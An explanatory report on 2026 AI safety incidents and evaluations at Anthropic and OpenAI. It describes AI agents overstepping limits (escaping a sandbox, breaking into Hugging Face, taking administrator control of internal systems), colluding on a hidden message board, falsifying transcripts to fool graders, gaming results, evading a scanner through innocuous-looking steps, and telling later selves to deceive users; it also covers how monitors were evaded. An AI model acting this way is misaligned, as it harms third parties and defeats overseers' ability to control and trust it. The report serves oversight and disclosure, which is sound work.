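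After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. For example, if a new model oversteps half as often as the old one but staff give it three times as much unsupervised work, the number of incidents rises by half.

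The count of a few dozen covers only what people or monitors noticed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, describes a monitoring system in which Opus 4.6 read most of the staff's agent sessions and passed the most suspicious to researchers, who read about 50 a week. The system found several of the most important incidents and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But in two cases where the model had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, the first stage raised a flag and the second filtered it out. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitor found a strategy that evaded it nearly every time, although Anthropic thinks the model was unlikely to find it unaided.

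Internal use gave Anthropic the chance to correct the model before release. Staff added training tasks that penalised the model for taking extra permissions, destroying things to get past an obstacle, or doing more than the user had asked. They deliberately made these tasks unlike the company's evaluations, so that a better score would not just reflect training on similar tasks. Anthropic reports a large improvement, and its monitors found no clear case of a cover-up by the final version.

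That evidence is encouraging but limited, because only six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the announcement, and the final version was in use for only part of that time. Anthropic also added scenarios to its audit that continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos had misbehaved. It acknowledges that a new model with equally serious faults in other situations would look safer than it is.

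Anthropic had also shared the early versions with a few pilot customers before making its most effective training changes. These customers reported no serious incidents, but they used the model on a small scale, so they would probably not have encountered behaviour this rare.

### How staff found the hacking ability

Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer show which is better. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts.

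Benchmarks built from old flaws are also open to contamination, since a model may have memorised the flaws in training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Anthropic got around both problems. For several weeks before the announcement, the team had the model look for flaws that nobody had yet reported, which it couldn't have memorised. Anthropic could also tell the software's maintainers what to fix.

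The team put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. Many copies of the model worked at once on different parts of the program. Another copy then checked each report to filter out flaws too minor to matter. For most of the flaws, the model needed no human help after the first instruction.

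Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

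Exploiting a flaw, or turning it into a working attack, takes a different skill from finding one. The team also measured this skill, mostly on software whose flaws were already known or repaired.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: 1,507 known flaws to reproduce from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: crashes in the two mildest grades | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
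| Open-source projects: complete takeover of the program | 0 | 10 |

In the Firefox test, each model tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since repaired. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. If the 181 came from the formal version of the test, which has 250 attempts, the success rate was about 72%.

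The 181 Firefox successes show that Mythos Preview could exploit a few flaws very reliably, but they are weaker evidence of how many kinds of flaw it could handle. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The test also ran one part of the browser without the protective layers that surround it on a real computer. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it used four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

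In a broader test on open-source software, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, in about a thousand projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview reached the top grade on ten fully patched programs, about one for every 700 entry points tested.

Readers had to take much of this on trust in April. Software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them. For some, it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had a particular document when it published the code. Anthropic also had outside contractors check 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

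In the external tests that Anthropic summarises, an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview became the first frontier model to complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It did not complete a second simulation based on industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sealed environment. The simulated company had no active defenders, and performance was still rising at the token limit.

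That snapshot was weaker than the model Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an "early" version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in security tests, from the much stronger version released to partners on 7 April. Some of the first published comparisons used the early version, so for about a month after the announcement, some of the independent evidence described a less capable model than the one partners were using. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May. It completed a company-network simulation called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

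### Could anyone have predicted it?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they say emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The quoted phrase describes Anthropic's aim. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see how much practice the model got in related skills.

An ability that nobody aimed for may still be predictable. A programmer who becomes much better at understanding code will usually become better at finding its flaws. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them. Anyone who expected a large general improvement therefore had reason to expect better hacking too.

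The size of the jump was harder to foresee. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at writing exploits unaided was close to zero. Extrapolating from that result to the next model would not have suggested a figure near 181.

A sudden jump in a score can come from a smaller improvement in the reliability of each step. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must work. An agent that gets each step right 77% of the time will finish about 0.5% of its attempts, because 0.77^20 is about 0.005. At 98% per step, it will finish about 67%. Making each step about a quarter more reliable therefore raises the final score more than a hundredfold. In the graded open-source test, mild crashes a little more than doubled while complete takeovers went from none to ten, which fits this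 explanation but can't prove it.

Scoring partial progress can therefore give testers earlier warning than counting finished attacks. Combining many tests also helps. Epoch AI put about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending that trend would have expected this level of ability around November 2026 and prepared for it several months too late.

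Epoch is less sure that there was a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognising flaws is easier than finding them in a large program, but this suggests that some of the skill already existed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers already used.

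Other outside assessments also describe Mythos Preview as part of an existing upward trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up at a time when performance in this field was "already rapidly improving". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model fits the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. On this view, the break was that developers could again build larger models, which they would have known before anyone tested the result.

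Anthropic's own measurements did show a break in general ability. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen date:

slope ratio = recent improvement per month ÷ earlier improvement per month

A ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace. Anthropic got between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date it chose, and attributes the acceleration to advances made by its human researchers. The range is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Anthropic therefore had reason to expect some surprising abilities, but couldn't tell how surprising they would be or in which field. In that position, it makes sense to test for dangerous skills, including ones nobody meant to train, after any large general improvement.

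### Late oversights and staff judgement

In the system card, Anthropic says it found "oversights late in our evaluation process" that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and overestimating how far monitors could rely on a model's written reasoning. It also says it isn't confident it has found every such problem.

The clearer of the two oversights concerns written reasoning. During training, the software that scores a model's answers is not supposed to see its reasoning. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make it less reliable to monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring software in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning attempts. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale.

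Anthropic doesn't know how much the training error changed the model's reasoning. In one test, a model must finish a hidden task while a monitor reads everything it writes. When the models wrote out long reasoning, earlier ones almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 4% of the time. The error may have contributed, but a more capable model might have done better anyway.

Anthropic doesn't say which oversight could have led it to underestimate its models, but it discloses two errors that could have had this effect. In its automated tests of AI research ability, a software bug limited models to 200,000 tokens of working memory even when they could use a million. In the Cybench exercises, the grading software marked some correct answers as wrong. Staff reran the Opus 4.6 research tests with the bug fixed, corrected the scores, and concluded that their earlier safety decisions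 still stood. Neither error is obscure, and Anthropic found both while testing a model it already believed to be exceptionally capable.

Even with working software, these tests could no longer show whether a model was below the AI research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Failing the automated research tasks had once been good evidence that a model was below the threshold. But Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed the marks meant to represent top human performance, so Anthropic had to rely on the opinions of people who worked with it.

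In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that further discussion with the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model, but did not follow up with them. Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. It calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

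The company's main evidence was daily experience with the model. In one session, the model wrote a technical tutorial with repeated factual errors, even after the user had asked it to check the facts. In another, it reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement, much as the agents in Epoch AI's later research test did. Based on this experience, an executive judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The company says it holds this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

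I think the conclusion was probably right.

Staff who use a model every day can see failures that no benchmark measures, and Epoch AI later found similar weaknesses in newer models using its research test. But staff assessments are hard for outsiders to check, and the staff work for a company that wants to sell the model. Each time staff credited Mythos Preview with a major discovery, Anthropic investigated and found that the model had contributed less than they claimed. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only the positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

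### Project Glasswing and restricted release

On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access only for security work, so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require these limits on the model's release. Managers chose them because of what the security team had found.

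Anthropic monitored partners for misuse and sorted suspicious activity into three levels of risk. It did not automatically block any of this activity, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers and a filter would have stopped both. Safety therefore depended mainly on choosing trustworthy partners. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, praised Anthropic for turning down the power that the flaws would have given it, and asked who would decide when others could have access.

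Glasswing probably sped up the search for flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch thinks the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

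The restriction gave defenders limited time. Attackers can still use a flaw after it is found, until the maintainer writes a fix and customers install it. Other developers were catching up. By mid-May, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the early version of Mythos Preview in security tests, but not the version partners had.

Restricting customers' access did not address the incidents inside Anthropic, where the model had been working with company systems since February. It also limited what the company could learn about how millions of ordinary users would treat the model and how the model would treat them, because only a small group of security professionals could use it. Anthropic warned its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous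 models", the kind of judgement that METR would later examine.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it said it planned to block the most dangerous security requests in models it released generally, and to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to design the safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, with modestly better security scores. By November, Anthropic was selling the 5.2 generation as the restricted Mythos and the public Fable, and was relying on those safeguards to make Fable public.

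## OpenAI's unreleased agents in 2026: what limited use and testing revealed

OpenAI also had to learn about some of its agents by watching them work. In May 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed this general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. The model passed the company's existing tests, and OpenAI let its staff use it in a limited, monitored way. Staff then saw the model act in ways the tests had not covered, and OpenAI suspended access until it had changed the model and its safeguards.

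### Why tests built for short tasks missed the problem

Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it ran on, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on this step.

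OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the technique. Six later record-setting entries cite it, one of them by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

A tester who stopped the model after half an hour would have seen only a failed attempt to publish, much like the older models' results. Longer sessions also give rare behaviour more chances to occur. A model with a 1% chance of overstepping in any given hour would overstep at least once in about 52% of three-day sessions (1 − 0.99^72 ≈ 0.52).

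OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions. A short test ends while the instruction is still recent, so it cannot show whether the model will still follow that instruction many hours later.

Many of the safeguards had a related weakness because they checked one action at a time. In another case, the model, while working on a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model got past it through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. The purpose was clear from the full record, but a safeguard that checked each step separately could not detect it.

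### What OpenAI changed, and how it checked the changes

OpenAI used the failures to write new tests that put the model in similar situations for similar lengths of time. It reports that improving a model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures for the improvement. Safer behaviour in real use matters more than the scores, because a test is only useful here if it predicts what happens outside it.

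OpenAI also trained the model to keep following instructions through long sessions. A new monitor checks the whole trajectory instead of single actions, and can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. Users can see more of what the model has done, and can let it continue if the monitor paused it by mistake.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of work settings where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity.

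This is modest evidence. The model's behavior varies between runs, and OpenAI could not reconstruct every setting exactly, so a replay without trouble may be due to chance or to those differences. The replays also covered only failures that staff had already noticed. The severity ratings look lenient, too. In one missed case, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, and that did no damage only because it timed out.

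After OpenAI restored limited access, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks. It published this account on 20 July. The same day, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is consistent with the account because it came from a security evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately left off the new safeguards, which protected everyday use by staff.

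### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that block cyberattacks and gave some agents far more tokens than its customers can use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

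OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found one another through an internal service that they turned into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, reached a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

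The technical account and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give dates for what the agents did and what staff noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another during training | No recorded sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet despite restrictions | At about this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
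| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | An alert led responders to the evaluation and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and let evaluations resume |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys | Unaware |
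| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, which then shut them out | Unaware |
| 16–17 July | Still active inside OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual activity started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | Evaluation runs stopped | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

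Some staff therefore knew about the message board weeks before the attack. But the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about it or did not understand what it meant, so OpenAI closed the network route and restarted the evaluations without changing the agents' behaviour. When agents are supposed to attack software as part of a test, staff can easily mistake a real attack for normal activity. OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

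Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a delay of about a week. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced while responding to the intrusion.

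The delay arose partly because OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

The training records already contained evidence of the model's tendencies. When OpenAI later searched them, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its search, so a search in June might have found less.

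The design of the evaluation also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

Very hard tasks, large budgets and few safeguards help testers find the limits of a model's ability, but they also brought out its worst behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attacks on systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about the product, but it does not make capability tests safe, because testers deliberately remove many of those protections.

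### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July. It blamed a combination of models that were trying to obtain the test solutions, and did not mention the number of agents or the message board. OpenAI revealed the message board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. By then it had invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved.

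Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which also gives a different account of the motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to check their records and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

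OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents' motive affects what a developer should guard against. If agents are only trying to get the answers, the developer can restrict access to the answers. Agents trying to fool a scoring program also have a reason to falsify the records that people use to supervise them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, showing one action when they had carried out another. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scoring program, not people.

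OpenAI's technical account, published the same day, states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But the investigators, who had not seen that account before publishing, reported altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which matters because OpenAI's new safeguards depend partly on reading such records.

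The investigators also found that some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, because the results might help other agents. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a person, but none did.

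These findings depended heavily on how much material OpenAI shared. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and the investigators began it with about 80 transcripts. By the August visits they had about 285, but when they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, covering slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board. The investigators did not discover that agents had successfully falsified records until they had this set.

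Even then, their access had limits:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.
- The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search the company's systems themselves.
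- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note it, nothing it removed was important to their conclusions.

The investigators took no payment. They admitted weighing the risk that their report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time, sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably, and could have misled them without their noticing.

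Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely, but without the prompt, other researchers cannot check how far the wording encouraged the agents to persist.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

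### Astra: a dangerous ability found before release

Two weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI found a problem with its next major model in time to delay the release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that tests over the previous few days, together with expert opinion, meant the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Under its safety policy, a model reaches that level if it can do either of the following:

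- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI rated Astra one level higher than its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold. This was a sensible way to use test scores, since a score usually shows only the minimum a model can do.

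OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

Astra's ability was only one cause of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

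By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these, used far fewer tokens, and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

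OpenAI then had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra overstepping on its own. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. When tested on attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and account monitoring.

To test whether the models would overstep their limits, OpenAI ran both on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, often tried to attack the surrounding systems, and Astra never did. OpenAI later reported similar results at launch. OpenAI also added a monitor to the product that can stop an agent when it appears to be doing something unauthorised, and warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

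OpenAI planned to give most customers a version of the model with limited hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the small group of testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Other defenders would get access later, once OpenAI was satisfied with how the model performed in that group.

The tests came in time to protect the public but late for OpenAI's own systems, because staff had already been working with Astra under controls that the company then decided were too weak. On 19 July, nearly three weeks before the announcement, agents running on another unreleased model from the same family had used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. OpenAI stresses that this model was not Astra and had different later training. Still, a closely related model had already shown in practice some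 of the skill that the August tests would measure.

### Publishing misbehaviour reports

In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another episode that OpenAI had known about and not made public. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and wrote in a post that Gizmodo quotes that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

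OpenAI published its framework on 16 September, with six reports of misbehaviour from the previous six months. It aims to report problems soon after observing them, even if it cannot yet explain or fix them. This is better than waiting until an investigation is finished, because other developers may be about to use models with the same fault.

*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the six reports. Two involve the summaries that a model writes for itself during compaction. In training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used these summaries to tell its later self to deceive the user. In one case, it told its later self to invent missing historical information and admit this only if asked. An unreleased model wrote 27 summaries telling its later self to ignore its constraints, although there was no obvious reward for doing so. In a third report, a model failed to find some government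 figures on residents' incomes and made up plausible ones.

Short tests would rarely catch such faults, because the model does not write these notes until a task has run for some time. Other testers can therefore use the reports to decide where to look. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It also covers only what OpenAI notices, and outsiders were the first to tell the public about both the Hugging Face and the wiki episodes.

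### Whether testing before release comes too late

In 2025 METR argued that public release is the wrong time to test a powerful model, because the model can be dangerous as soon as it exists. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may cause harm on its own while working inside the company. In 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, also argued that testing has to start before release.

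The Hugging Face incident supports them. Most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule requiring testing only before release would not have applied to it. Astra's case also supports them, since someone who stole it could have used its hacking ability however carefully OpenAI restricted its customers.

Supporters of limited internal use can reply that it caught faults in the long-running model that existing tests had missed. OpenAI itself presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from each. Testers probably couldn't have written good tests for that model in advance, because they had never seen a model spend an hour looking for a way to publish its results.

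Use does reveal things that tests do not, as the reply says, but that doesn't justify skipping tests before internal use. OpenAI also needed more than use to catch the long-running model's faults. People and software were watching the model, and someone was prepared to suspend access. Agents had much less supervision in the training and evaluation runs that led to the Hugging Face incident, and they misused the shared service for more than two months, from May to July. Staff who saw part of the problem let the work continue.

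Earlier testing alone would not have been enough either, because the break-in happened during a test. A company that tests the capabilities of stronger models earlier also needs secure systems to run the tests in and people with the authority to stop them.

OpenAI's August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. When the monitor reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

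## OpenAI's attempt to forecast behaviour by replaying real conversations

Most tests of behaviour use prompts written or chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Such prompts can show that a model sometimes lies to users, but not how often it will lie in millions of ordinary conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating such rates before release. The developer takes conversations that people had with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the reply goes wrong. After release, the developer repeats the count on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

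### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The new model writes its own reply, in a copy of the real product that is as close as staff can make it.
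3. Auditing software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, a grading model counts the replies that show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, staff run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model whether a train runs on Sundays. The replay removes the old model's answer and has the new model respond to the same question. If the new model says it checked the timetable but never opened it, the grader counts one case of lying about tools. Because staff sample conversations at random, the share of bad replies estimates the rate in real use, which it wouldn't if they picked prompts for difficulty.

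The replay covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

A forecast can also match the rate of misbehaviour measured after release when both are too low. The same graders produce both numbers, so if they miss half of a model's lies before release and half afterwards, the forecast will still look accurate.

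The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results therefore cover a chatbot with a few tools and are weak evidence about agents on long tasks.

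### How accurate the forecasts were

The team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate speech or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. The researchers measure error as a ratio:

error = forecast ÷ actual rate, or actual rate ÷ forecast, whichever is larger

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across the forecasts for the GPT-5 series, with the largest errors at roughly ten times. A perfect forecast would have an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a fault that affects one reply in 500 from one that affects one in 50,000, but too large to confirm that a new model is 20% more honest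 than the last.

Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the quality varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
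| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled from one model to the next, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. A developer with that forecast could retrain the model before launch. The replay also predicted that the rate of made-up facts would fall sharply, but it rose.

The team compared the replay method with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses involved extremist content. No model had failed the older tests for that content, so they could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the replay's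 lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions against 7, out of 10.

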